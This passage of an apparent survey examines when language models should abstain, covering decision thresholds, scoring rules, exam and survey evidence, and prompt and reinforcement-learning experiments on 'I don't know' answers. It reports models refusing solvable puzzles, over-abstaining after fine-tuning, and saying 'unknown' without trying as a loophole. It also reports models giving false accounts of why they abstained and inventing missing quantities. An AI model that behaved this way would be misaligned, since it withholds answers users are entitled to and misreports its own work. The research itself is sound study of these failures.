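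*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) states Chow's rule with a separate rejection cost for each case. An AI agent's abstentions also hurt some users more than others, since a user may have nobody else to ask. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. By the general formula, the agent needs confidence above 0.75 to answer if abstaining scores 0. If abstaining loses 1 point because it leaves the user with nothing, the threshold drops to 0.5.

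Cheng and colleagues also extend the rule to numerical predictions, where the probability of being exactly right means little because most predictions are slightly off. If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible values, and the system should abstain when their variance exceeds the penalty for abstaining. For a delivery date with a standard deviation of three days, the variance is 9, so the system should give a date only if the penalty for abstaining is more than 9.

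### Targets for errors or coverage

A developer who can't say how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention may still have a target, such as answering at least 70% of questions or keeping wrong answers below one in ten. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that either target leads to the same kind of strategy as a known penalty for errors. The system answers when its chance of being wrong is below a cutoff and abstains when it is above. For questions exactly at the cutoff, it may have to choose at random whether to answer.

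Suppose a system is 95% sure of its answers to 40 questions, 80% sure on 30 and 50% sure on another 30, and that these figures are accurate. If it has to answer 70 questions, it can answer the first two groups and expect to get 62 right, a selective accuracy of 89%. If it has to keep its expected error rate to 10%, it can answer the first group and 20 questions from the second. It can then expect two errors in the first group and four in the second, or six in 60 answers.

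Under the second target, the system gives 20 answers that each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong, because the safer answers leave room for them under the 10% limit. It declines ten other questions on which it is equally confident. With a penalty of 1 or 3 per error, it should answer all 30. A developer who sets an error target should therefore expect some abstentions that carry no information about the question.

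Moving the cutoff from strict to lenient traces the *risk–coverage curve*, which plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage. In this example the error rate is 5% at 40% coverage, 11% at 70% and 23% at 100%. If the system abstained at random, its expected error rate would be 23% at every level of coverage. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the expected error rate for a randomly chosen coverage target.

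The curve depends only on how the system ranks the questions. If the system reported 60%, 50% and 40% confidence for the three groups, its curve would be the same, but with a penalty of 3 it would decline all 100 questions when it should answer 70. A good risk–coverage curve shows that a system ranks its stronger answers above its weaker ones, but not that it will abstain at the right point for a stated penalty.

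### Stopping partway through

So far the system has decided once, with a fixed p. A model that reasons in writing could reconsider after every step, since its chance of success changes as it works. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that earns 1 for a right final answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining at any point. Under the paper's rule, the model abstains as soon as its probability of ending with a right answer falls below that reward, which plays the role of t.

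They estimate the probability with a *probe*, a small network that reads the language model's internal state after each token (a word or part of a word). They train the probe on finished solutions labelled right or wrong. The probe determines when to stop, so the language model cannot use the option as a loophole.

They tested the method on two small open models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows results on the competition-level mathematics problems in OlympiadBench. The cutoff was set so that each method abstained on 90% of the problems. The last row is calculated from the figures above it.

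| | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering everything | 16% | 43% |
| Selective accuracy, best competing method | 34% | 75% |
| Selective accuracy, stopping partway | 64% | 91% |
| Right answers left per 100 problems | 6 | 9 |

Stopping partway had the highest selective accuracy at every abstention rate tested. Asking the models beforehand whether they could answer correctly was often no better than never abstaining. Stopping partway also saves computation. When the model abstained on 10% of problems, it saved 63% to 86% as much as declining before starting, and when the model abstained on 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as much.

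The last row shows the price. Qwen would have solved about 34 of the 90 problems per hundred that it abandoned. That is a sensible trade only if handing a problem to someone else is worth a good deal. (The paper states that a lower reward for abstaining gives higher selective accuracy, but its own rule and results imply the opposite. A lower reward means fewer abstentions, and selective accuracy rose with the abstention rate.)

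Assuming that the estimated probabilities are perfect, Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule never scores lower on average than a model that always finishes its answer or one that decides whether to abstain only at the start. Under the same assumption, they prove the rule optimal only for a model that already writes the best possible answer, and such a model would not need to abstain on any question that has a right answer.

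For other models, the rule can stop too early. Suppose abstaining earns 0.5 and the current chance of success is 0.4. One more step will show whether the approach works, and the chance is equally likely to rise to 0.8 or fall to 0. The rule stops now and earns 0.5, but a model that took the extra step and abstained only if the approach failed would average 0.65. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the extra step reduces the reward by less than 0.15. Davidov and colleagues call this benefit the "option value of waiting", and because of it they can't guarantee that their rule beats one that checks at a fixed later point.

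### When finding the answer takes effort

Chow's rule treats p, the chance of being right, as fixed, but a system can often raise it by searching, calculating or running a test. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and that this work raises p from 0.4 to 0.9 but uses time and computation worth 0.3 points. Guessing immediately is then worth 0.4 points on average, and doing the work first is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If "I don't know" earns more than 0.6, the system does best to say so without doing the work.

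With a credit of 0.75, the worked answer would clear the threshold at 0.9. A system should answer if it has already done the work and abstain if it hasn't started.

The credit and penalty versions also stop being equivalent. With a penalty of 3, which sets the same threshold of 0.75, working is worth 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 and abstaining is worth 0, so the system should work. Converting a credit into a penalty widens the gaps between the scores, here by a factor of four, while the deduction for the work stays the same.

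| Threshold | Value of working, credit version | Value of abstaining, credit version | Value of working, penalty version | Value of abstaining, penalty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.6** | 0 | **0.6** | 0 |
| 0.5 | **0.6** | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | **0.75** | **0.3** | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.9** | −0.3 | **0** |

Bold marks the better choice. Guessing without working is never the best choice in this table.

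A system that says "unknown" without trying is using a loophole, even though it truly doesn't know the answer. Its confidence of 40% may be perfectly calibrated, and it can pass Moon's threshold checks. Even forcing it to answer could mislead. If the system guesses when forced, it will be right 40% of the time and its abstention will look justified. If being forced makes it do the work, it will be right 90% of the time and the same abstention will look like a failure to try. The Kendra puzzle is ambiguous in this way because the follow-up that produced the right answer also asked for more care.

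### Scoring rules that reward effort

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to pay someone for information when nobody can observe how hard they worked. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) considers a yes-or-no question on which a student starts with no idea of the answer. Working costs the student c and reveals the answer with probability q; otherwise it reveals nothing. The cheapest scheme that gets the student to work and report honestly pays 2c/q for a right answer, c/q for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

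Two constraints produce these numbers. First, a student whose work has failed could still guess and be right half the time, so "don't know" must pay at least half as much as a right answer. Second, a student could say "don't know" without doing any work. Working is worthwhile only if the extra reward for a right answer, multiplied by the chance q of finding it, covers the cost of the work, c. A right answer must therefore pay at least c/q more than "don't know". The cheapest scheme meets both constraints exactly, so "don't know" pays what a blind guess would earn on average.

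If a right answer earns 1 point, c is 0.3 and q is 0.8, the credit for "don't know" must be between 0.5 and 0.625. If it is below 0.5, a student who works and finds nothing will guess, and if it is above 0.625, the student won't start the work. If the work succeeded only half the time, no credit would be suitable, because it would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.4. A test that gives the same credit on every question can therefore encourage honest effort on the easier questions and discourage it on the harder ones.

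The problem came up in real classrooms that used *peer grading*, in which students mark each other's work and a teacher scores their marks against the true ones. The usual method is a *proper scoring rule*, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Rewarding honest reports isn't enough if a student can honestly report having no particular view. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) say in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that the failure of the classical rules in peer grading prompted their research.

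Suppose a student grades work whose true mark is 0.7 or 0.9, equally often. The common quadratic rule scores the student by subtracting the square of the error from 1. Always reporting the average, 0.8, without reading anything scores 0.99, and perfect grading scores 1.00, so careful reading adds only 0.01. Li and colleagues prove that the strongest incentive comes from a "V-shaped" rule, which gives the lowest expected reward to someone whose belief is still the average. Under this rule, a student who reports a mark above the average gains in proportion to how far the true mark exceeds the average, and loses if the true mark is below it. The reverse holds for reports below the average. In this example, careful reading would add 0.0625, about six times as much, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

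To set the V-shaped rule, the teacher must know what a student would say without doing any work. If the teacher doesn't know this, the quadratic rule is a reasonable fallback. Li and colleagues show that its worst-case performance is within a constant factor of the best possible without that knowledge. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) also finds settings in which the quadratic rule, or a logarithmic one, gives the strongest incentive. For a language model, the equivalent would be the answer it gives without reasoning, which a tester can collect.

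Adding up separate scores for many small questions can badly weaken the incentive to study. If a grading sheet has n items and work on each has only a 1-in-n chance of revealing anything, the incentive shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the usual sum but doesn't shrink under the best rule. Li and colleagues instead let the student choose, after studying all the items, which one will count. The student can then admit ignorance on most items but must have learned something about at least one. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) shows that when effort is spread over time, the rule that produces the most effort may need to be more complicated than a reward for a correct guess.

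### How people respond to penalties and "don't know" options

Several large exams penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. People with the same knowledge don't always respond to the penalty in the same way. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, an experiment with practice questions from an SAT history test, everyone answered every question when there was no penalty. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups didn't differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap, and people who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020) reports that when Chile removed the penalty from its national college entrance exam,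 the gender gap in skipped questions shrank, and so did gaps in scores, mainly among high performers. But penalties don't always put women at a disadvantage. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Perrone and Funk (2016) randomly varied which questions carried penalties in an exam for more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women outscored men on both parts, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently from others, but their overall scores didn't differ. The number of questions someone skips therefore depends on their willingness to guess as well as their knowledge.

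Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether a "no opinion" option lets people admit ignorance or invites them to avoid thinking. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues tested this with nine experiments in three household surveys. The option attracted people with the least education most strongly, and it reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. They concluded that it encourages *satisficing*, or settling for an easy response instead of working out an opinion, and many polling organisations stopped offering it. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans about eight political issues and offered half of them a "don't know" option. The option again produced more non-answers, but the people who had it and still gave an opinion were more confident in that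 opinion, which suggests that it had filtered out some guesses. Where it changed estimated support for a policy, the change was usually one to three percentage points, mostly on less prominent issues and among people who knew little about politics. One participant, who answered "don't know" about the estate tax and was then asked again without that option, wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

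## Prompt experiments: adding the option and stating the penalty

Survey researchers test a "don't know" option by offering it to half their respondents. Language models allow a closer comparison, because the same model can answer the same questions with and without the option.

### Adding "unknown" to true-or-false puzzles

Ling and colleagues made this comparison with three models and 1,000 logic puzzles, half from FLD and half from FOLIO. Half of the hypotheses were true and half were false, so "unknown" was never correct. In the first prompt, they asked whether a hypothesis was true or false given the facts. In the second, they asked whether it was true, false or undetermined, and added Unknown to the list of answers (Uncertain for FOLIO). With the second prompt, on average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models chose the new answer on 34.5% of the puzzles.

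| | Right without the option | Right with it | Chose "unknown" | Selective accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FLD:* DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| *FLD:* GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| *FLD:* Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| *FOLIO:* DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| *FOLIO:* GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
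| *FOLIO:* Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. In every row it is higher than the accuracy without the option, so the abstentions carried some information. Per 100 puzzles, the models gave about 20 fewer right answers and about 15 fewer wrong ones with the option. That lowers the score if errors carry no penalty. With a penalty of 3 per error, the option would have raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.42, and the two prompts score the same at a penalty of about 1.4. Because the prompt named no penalty, we can't conclude from the fall in accuracy alone that the models abstained too much.

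Ling and colleagues also added "unknown" as a fifth choice to four exam-style tests that normally have four options, but it had little effect there. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and no model chose "unknown" on more than 7.4% of any test's questions. Relabelling the true-or-false answers as A, B and C made little difference, so the lettering doesn't explain why the option mattered less on the exam-style tests.

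Difficulty doesn't explain the difference either, because GPT-5.4-nano abstained more often on the questions it was better at answering. Without the option, it got 84% of the FOLIO puzzles right, and it abstained on 22% of them when it could. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil-service exams, it got only 51% right but abstained on 6%. This is the best evidence in the study that the form of a question affects abstention separately from what the model knows. A likely explanation is that failing to find a proof in a logic puzzle gives some reason to think that none exists, whereas an exam question with four options normally has a right answer among them.

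### Replacing "unknown" with a random word

Next, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with other labels. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" drew about as many abstentions, although the first describes the facts and the second describes the model. The unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" drew almost as many, within 6.2 points of "Unknown". One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

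They conclude that the extra option itself triggers the abstentions and that its meaning is irrelevant. The prompt doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In the "Cerulean" runs, the instruction still asked whether the hypothesis was true, false or undetermined, then listed True, False and Cerulean as the possible answers. A model that had found no proof could reasonably infer that "Cerulean" meant undetermined. A fairer test would add "Cerulean" to the original instruction, which mentions only true and false.

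The abstentions were also stable. Moving the option to first or second place changed the rate by at most 4.1 points, and raising the randomness setting changed it by at most 7.4. Given three more tries at the puzzles they had abstained on, the models abstained every time on 66% of them. They abstained more often on puzzles that need longer proofs, but the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

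### What the models could have answered

Ling and colleagues returned to each puzzle on which a model had abstained and required it to choose true or false. The models were right 66.1% of the time. The follow-up was the same leading one as in the Kendra case, so this figure may overstate how well the models would have done without that prompting.

In the original run, without the option, the models were right on about 58% of the puzzles they later declined, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is a rough estimate that assumes their other answers stayed the same when the option was added.

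The study's appendix uses the 66% to estimate how often the models knew the answer. If a model knows the answer to some of the puzzles and guesses the rest with even odds, the share it knows is 2 × 0.661 − 1, or about 32%. Ling and colleagues call this a strict lower bound, but a model that was certain of no answer and had a 66% chance of being right on every puzzle would produce the same figure. Starting from 58% instead would give about 15%.

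Results also differed widely between models and datasets, from 52.5% right to 83.4%. The lowest figure belongs to GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, the combination with the most abstentions, and it is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. That one combination supplied about a third of all the abstentions in the experiment. The most striking number in the table, 69.4%, therefore seems to come largely from puzzles that the model could not reliably solve. (Kendra's puzzle belongs to this group, so the full proof that the model wrote for it may not be typical.)

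The researchers then asked the models why they had abstained. The models could reply that the puzzle had been too difficult and they had given up, or that the given information was insufficient for any answer. Across the six combinations, the models chose the second reply, which was always false, in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

Ling and colleagues read this as a gap between what the models can do and what they report about themselves. A simpler reading is that the models wrongly concluded that the premises didn't settle the answer, then repeated that conclusion. The available replies also didn't include one for a model that could have answered but hadn't. Under either reading, the result fits Ren and colleagues' finding that models trained for reasoning tend to attribute their own failures to the question.

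### Looking for the answer behind the abstention

If a model works out the answer but still writes "unknown", its written reasoning should reveal the answer. Ling and colleagues checked this by using DeBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether each piece of reasoning supported the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. Across all the puzzles, DeBERTa failed to recover the right answer from 34.4% of the reasoning written without the "unknown" option and 37.0% of the reasoning written with it. Adding the option lowered accuracy on the same puzzles by nearly 20 points, so it seemed to have harmed the reasoning much less than the final answers.

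That comparison includes all the puzzles the models went on to answer. On the puzzles where they abstained, the checker found the right answer in the reasoning 40.6% of the time, the opposite answer 37.4% of the time and no verdict in the rest. When it found a verdict, the verdict was right 52% of the time, no better than chance. According to the main text, the reasoning preserves the correct answer, but the appendix includes the caveat that this check cannot establish that.

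The second check examined the internal processing of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model that is available at several stages of training. A language model processes text in layers, and a method called the *logit lens* estimates from each layer which word the model will produce next. Listing "unknown" among the permitted answers raised that word's score mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. The average rise in those layers, on a logarithmic scale, was 13.9 in the version fine-tuned on example responses, 4.7 in the base model and 0.6 in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning.

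Ling and colleagues describe this as a late override of a correct answer, but they did not look for "true" or "false" in the earlier layers, so they did not observe a correct answer being replaced. The prompt that offered the option also told the model to choose "unknown" if the facts didn't determine the conclusion. A model that follows instructions should give a word a higher score after learning that it may use it. The measurement shows where the score for "unknown" rises, and that fine-tuning on examples makes the rise larger.

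A comparison of Gemma 4 models also suggests that fine-tuning contributes to abstention. In the two smallest sizes, instruction-tuned versions were more accurate than the base models but also abstained more. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with roughly one extra point of mistaken abstention. In the two largest sizes, of 26 and 31 billion parameters, the accuracy gain remained, but the gap in abstention almost closed because the tuned models abstained less and the base models abstained more than their smaller counterparts. Size seems to weaken tuning's effect on abstention, but these results don't show that large models are free of mistaken abstention.

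### A poor bet and a false statement

One complaint about these abstentions is that the models should have answered because the odds were good enough. A separate complaint is that "unknown" was untrue.

The first depends on the stakes. With a 66% chance of being right and a penalty of 3, answering has an expected score of −0.36, so a model should abstain. With a penalty of 1, the expected score is 0.32, so it should answer. Since the prompt stated neither penalty, a model that abstained at 66% made a defensible choice. But 66% is an average. In the combination where forced answers were right 83.4% of the time, answering would have been better even with a penalty of 3. And if the 66% mixes puzzles the models could solve with ones they could only guess at, abstaining on the solvable ones was a mistake at almost any penalty.

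The second complaint applies at every penalty. "Unknown" here meant that the facts left the hypothesis undetermined, which was false for all 1,000 puzzles. But the prompt gave the models no accurate way to report a failed search. A model that had looked for a proof and found none could only guess or say that the facts didn't settle the hypothesis. Offering both "the facts don't settle it" and "I couldn't work it out", as Ren and colleagues did, would let a model report a failed search accurately.

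The models did choose "unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer. On 600 further puzzles where it was correct, they chose it 85.1% of the time. If true, false and undetermined puzzles were equally common, about 55% of their "unknown" answers would be correct. That is better than chance, but a reader would still need to check an "unknown" answer before acting on it.

None of this shows how many of the abstentions were loophole use, because failed searches and searches cut short both end in the same label. Ling and colleagues recommend extended reasoning as a remedy. Zheng and colleagues' results support that recommendation, since most of GPT-5.4's wrong "unknown" answers disappeared when it reasoned at length.

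### Telling the model the stakes

A prompt can also state how errors and abstentions will be scored, which makes clear whether 66% is good enough. Kalai and colleagues call this an *open rubric*. In their 2026 *Nature* article, they tested it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using factual questions from SimpleQA. They offered credit for abstaining that corresponded to thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a threshold of 0, they told the models to make their best guess.

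The table gives the average score per question with a penalty of 1. The first column is the accuracy each model reached when told to guess. It is also roughly the score the model could reach if it answered only the questions it would guess correctly and declined the rest.

| | Accuracy when told to guess | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
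| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model. With one exception, the models also abstained more each time the threshold rose, as honest use requires. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained sensibly even without being told the penalty. Judging from its scores, it declined about a third of the questions by default. When told to guess, it gained nine points of accuracy. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on only a little over a quarter of the questions it had been declining.

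But the models did not abstain nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. By the threshold formula, the average score is negative exactly when selective accuracy is below the threshold. With the penalty of 9, answering was worthwhile only above 90% confidence, but fewer than 90% of each model's answers were right.

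A model can fail like this in two ways. It might apply the threshold correctly but be overconfident, for example by treating answers that are right 70% of the time as 95% certain. Or it might estimate its chances fairly well but not act on the estimate. Kalai and colleagues describe the result as overconfidence, but scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two causes.

The last column of the table shows the results of a consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The check raised every model's score even when the prompt had already stated the penalty, including at the higher penalties. Disagreement between the two answers was a usable warning of error, which suggests that the models may have had information they did not use in a single attempt.

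### Large penalties with little effect

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to stated penalties. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 and with no stated penalty. The prompt allowed "I don't know", gave the points for each outcome and told the model to maximise its expected reward. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

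On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, abstention stayed close to zero at every penalty. On MedQA, which consists of medical licensing questions, the models never abstained in about 70,000 responses, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. Even the best of them would have scored about −5 per question with a penalty of 100. (Mohamadi and colleagues state that every model's score was already negative with a penalty of 5, but a 6% error rate would give a score of about 0.64.)

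A count of exactly zero on MedQA is strange, because the three models tested by Ling and colleagues chose "unknown" on 0.6% to 2.5% of its questions even with no penalty. The program that extracted the answers may not have recognised the fifth option, and this is worth checking.

The pattern did not hold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both rates with the penalty are still far too low for a threshold of 99%, but the increases weaken the conclusion of Mohamadi and colleagues that prompts cannot override training that favours answering.

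Several things could explain why the models of Kalai and colleagues responded more:

| | Kalai and colleagues | Mohamadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Obscure facts | School mathematics, medicine, graduate science |
| Typical accuracy | 46–71% when told to guess | 85–96% on GSM8K, 24–74% on GPQA |
| Stakes in the prompt | Credit for abstaining | Points for each outcome |
| Form of the option | Free reply | Free reply on GSM8K, fifth listed choice on the others |
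| Models | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others |

Difficulty probably explains much of this. Suppose a model gets 95% of school mathematics problems right and can't tell which ones it will miss. It should answer all of them whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is below 19, so flat abstention rates at penalties of 1 and 5 are close to correct. The flat rates are a fault only at the two largest penalties. The rise in abstention on GPQA, where the same models made many more errors under the same kind of prompt, fits this explanation.

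Some of the remaining errors may not be errors. In one GSM8K problem, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah. His pay then rises by 40%, and the problem says that the two salaries "increased simultaneously". DeepSeek-V3 noted the ambiguity, drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply and then answered $99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues present this as a wrong answer that the model gave despite recognising its doubt. But $99,076.92 is the correct combined salary if both salaries rose by 40%. If the answer key is wrong, the model could not have avoided the penalty by judging its mathematics better, but it might have avoided it by answering "I don't know" because of the ambiguity.

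Wording may matter too. A model instructed to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward" is being asked for an answer, and it has to convert points into a threshold itself. Kalai and colleagues give the threshold in one sample wording, which instructs the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. They also ran a small comparison between credits for abstaining and penalties for errors and found similar performance, so the choice between those two seems unimportant.

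Listing the option as a fifth choice may also be a cause, since models rarely picked such a choice in the exam-style tests of Ling and colleagues. It can't explain the GSM8K result, where "I don't know" was a free-form reply. The two experiments also used different models, so the newer ones may be better at abstaining. Testing the same models with both prompts on both sets of questions would separate these explanations.

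The small models that Moon tested failed in the opposite way, abstaining on most questions whatever the threshold. A model that almost never responds to the stakes can have either a low or a high abstention rate.

### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

All the questions in the last two experiments were supposed to have settled answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions they should decline to answer. It combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 such questions. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others are matters of opinion, depend on recent events or leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks what dose of a drug to give it. The researchers also made their own questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

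In the main tests, the prompts generally didn't offer an "unknown" option. Models could abstain in their own words, and asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise also counted as abstaining. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample of about 150 responses. Its prompt included the dataset's label for whether the tested model should abstain, which could have biased its verdicts towards the label and made every model look better. This should matter less when comparing models with each other.

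The main measure was *recall*, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Among the 20 models, all from 2024 and early 2025, Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average, 0.71, and GPT-4o reached 0.69. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion. Recall varied far more between datasets, from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Mistaken abstentions were rare on most datasets, but much more common in the logic puzzles above. One difference is that the prompts here did not include the word "unknown".

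### Reasoning training and a better system prompt

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for extended reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from.

| | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, built from it | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Reasoning training raised accuracy slightly and lowered recall by 24 points on average. Recall also fell in mathematics, where such models are strongest. When a problem was missing a quantity, s1.1 sometimes invented one and solved the problem. Letting it reason longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The written reasoning often contained doubt that was missing from the final answer.

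Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the lower recall, since OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, about the same as the ordinary models. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed the Tülu 3 models through successive stages of training and singled out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as harmful. On average, however, this stage lowered recall by only 0.01 in the larger model and 0.02 in the smaller one, much less than in the two comparisons above.

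Zheng and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4, a newer model, imply that at high reasoning effort it got at least 97% of the undetermined logic puzzles right and rarely answered "unknown" to the others. More reasoning didn't make the model less willing to say that the facts were insufficient. But the puzzles were self-contained and always listed "unknown" as an option, so the model could behave quite differently on a vague question from a real user.

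Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions before the user's question. It instructed the model to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption, and to pick from a list of choices only if the question was well specified. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models. Besides making "I don't know" an option, the prompt explained when to use it and when to ask for clarification instead.

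They found no significant loss of *precision*, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. This is encouraging, but precision can hold steady while a model declines more questions it could have answered, as long as its appropriate abstentions rise in proportion. For example, a model that goes from 60 appropriate and 6 mistaken abstentions to 80 and 8 has the same precision but declines two more questions it could have answered.

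## Training experiments: rewarding "I don't know"

Prompts changed how often models abstained, but seldom by as much as the stakes required. Researchers have also trained models to abstain, at first by supervised fine-tuning. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. Their three models, of 3 to 13 billion parameters, declined 87% to 99% of questions with false premises or invented concepts, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. Those test sets contained only questions that the models should have declined, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

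Later versions replaced the wrong answers with a plain "I don't know", and models began declining questions they could answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B this way on factual questions, then tested it on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It declined 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before fine-tuning. One reason for such over-abstention, according to *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), is that the labels record what the model knew at the start, but its knowledge changes as it trains. In one test, a model improved during fine-tuning on 69% of the questions it had usually got wrong, and the labels would still have trained it to decline them.

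### Why rewarding only right answers erodes abstention

Reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers instead of training it on fixed labels. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so Kalai and colleagues' argument about accuracy-only tests applies at every update. Training makes responses more likely when they score above average, which a lucky guess can do and an abstention can't, so guesses replace abstentions.

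Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured the effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on problems that were unsolvable as written. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less after training.

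In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one. The problem gives the average of the rest and asks which number was erased. In the original version, the integers start at 1. The modified version omits this, so many answers are possible, but the trained model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 on these and 0 on the solvable ones. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

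| | Usual training | With 10% unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K problems right | 90% | 85% |
| Competition problems (AMC 2023) right | 57% | 50% |

Their conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge goes further than the evidence. The tests included no factual questions that had answers, so the 99% could come from a model that declines every factual question. Training was also meant to reward "I don't know" only on undetermined problems. On a solvable problem that was too hard for the model, that answer earned no more than a wrong guess. In a manual check, about 13% of the problems rewritten by o3-mini failed, so training probably rewarded "I don't know" on some problems that had solutions.

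The right proportion varied by model. At 10%, the smallest model declined only 4% of the unsolvable word problems, and it didn't learn to decline them until the proportion reached 30%. At 50%, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

### Three rewards instead of two

Wei and colleagues used a ternary reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model therefore earns more on average by answering than by abstaining when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The researchers trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

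Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If both earn −1, neither is above average, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. With the ternary reward, the abstention earns 0 against an average of −0.5, so training makes it more likely. If the other response is correct and earns 1, the average is 0.5 and training makes the abstention less likely. Whether the ternary reward encourages abstention on a question therefore depends on the model's other responses to that question.

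Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. These are Llama's results on CRAG when it also received retrieved documents:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
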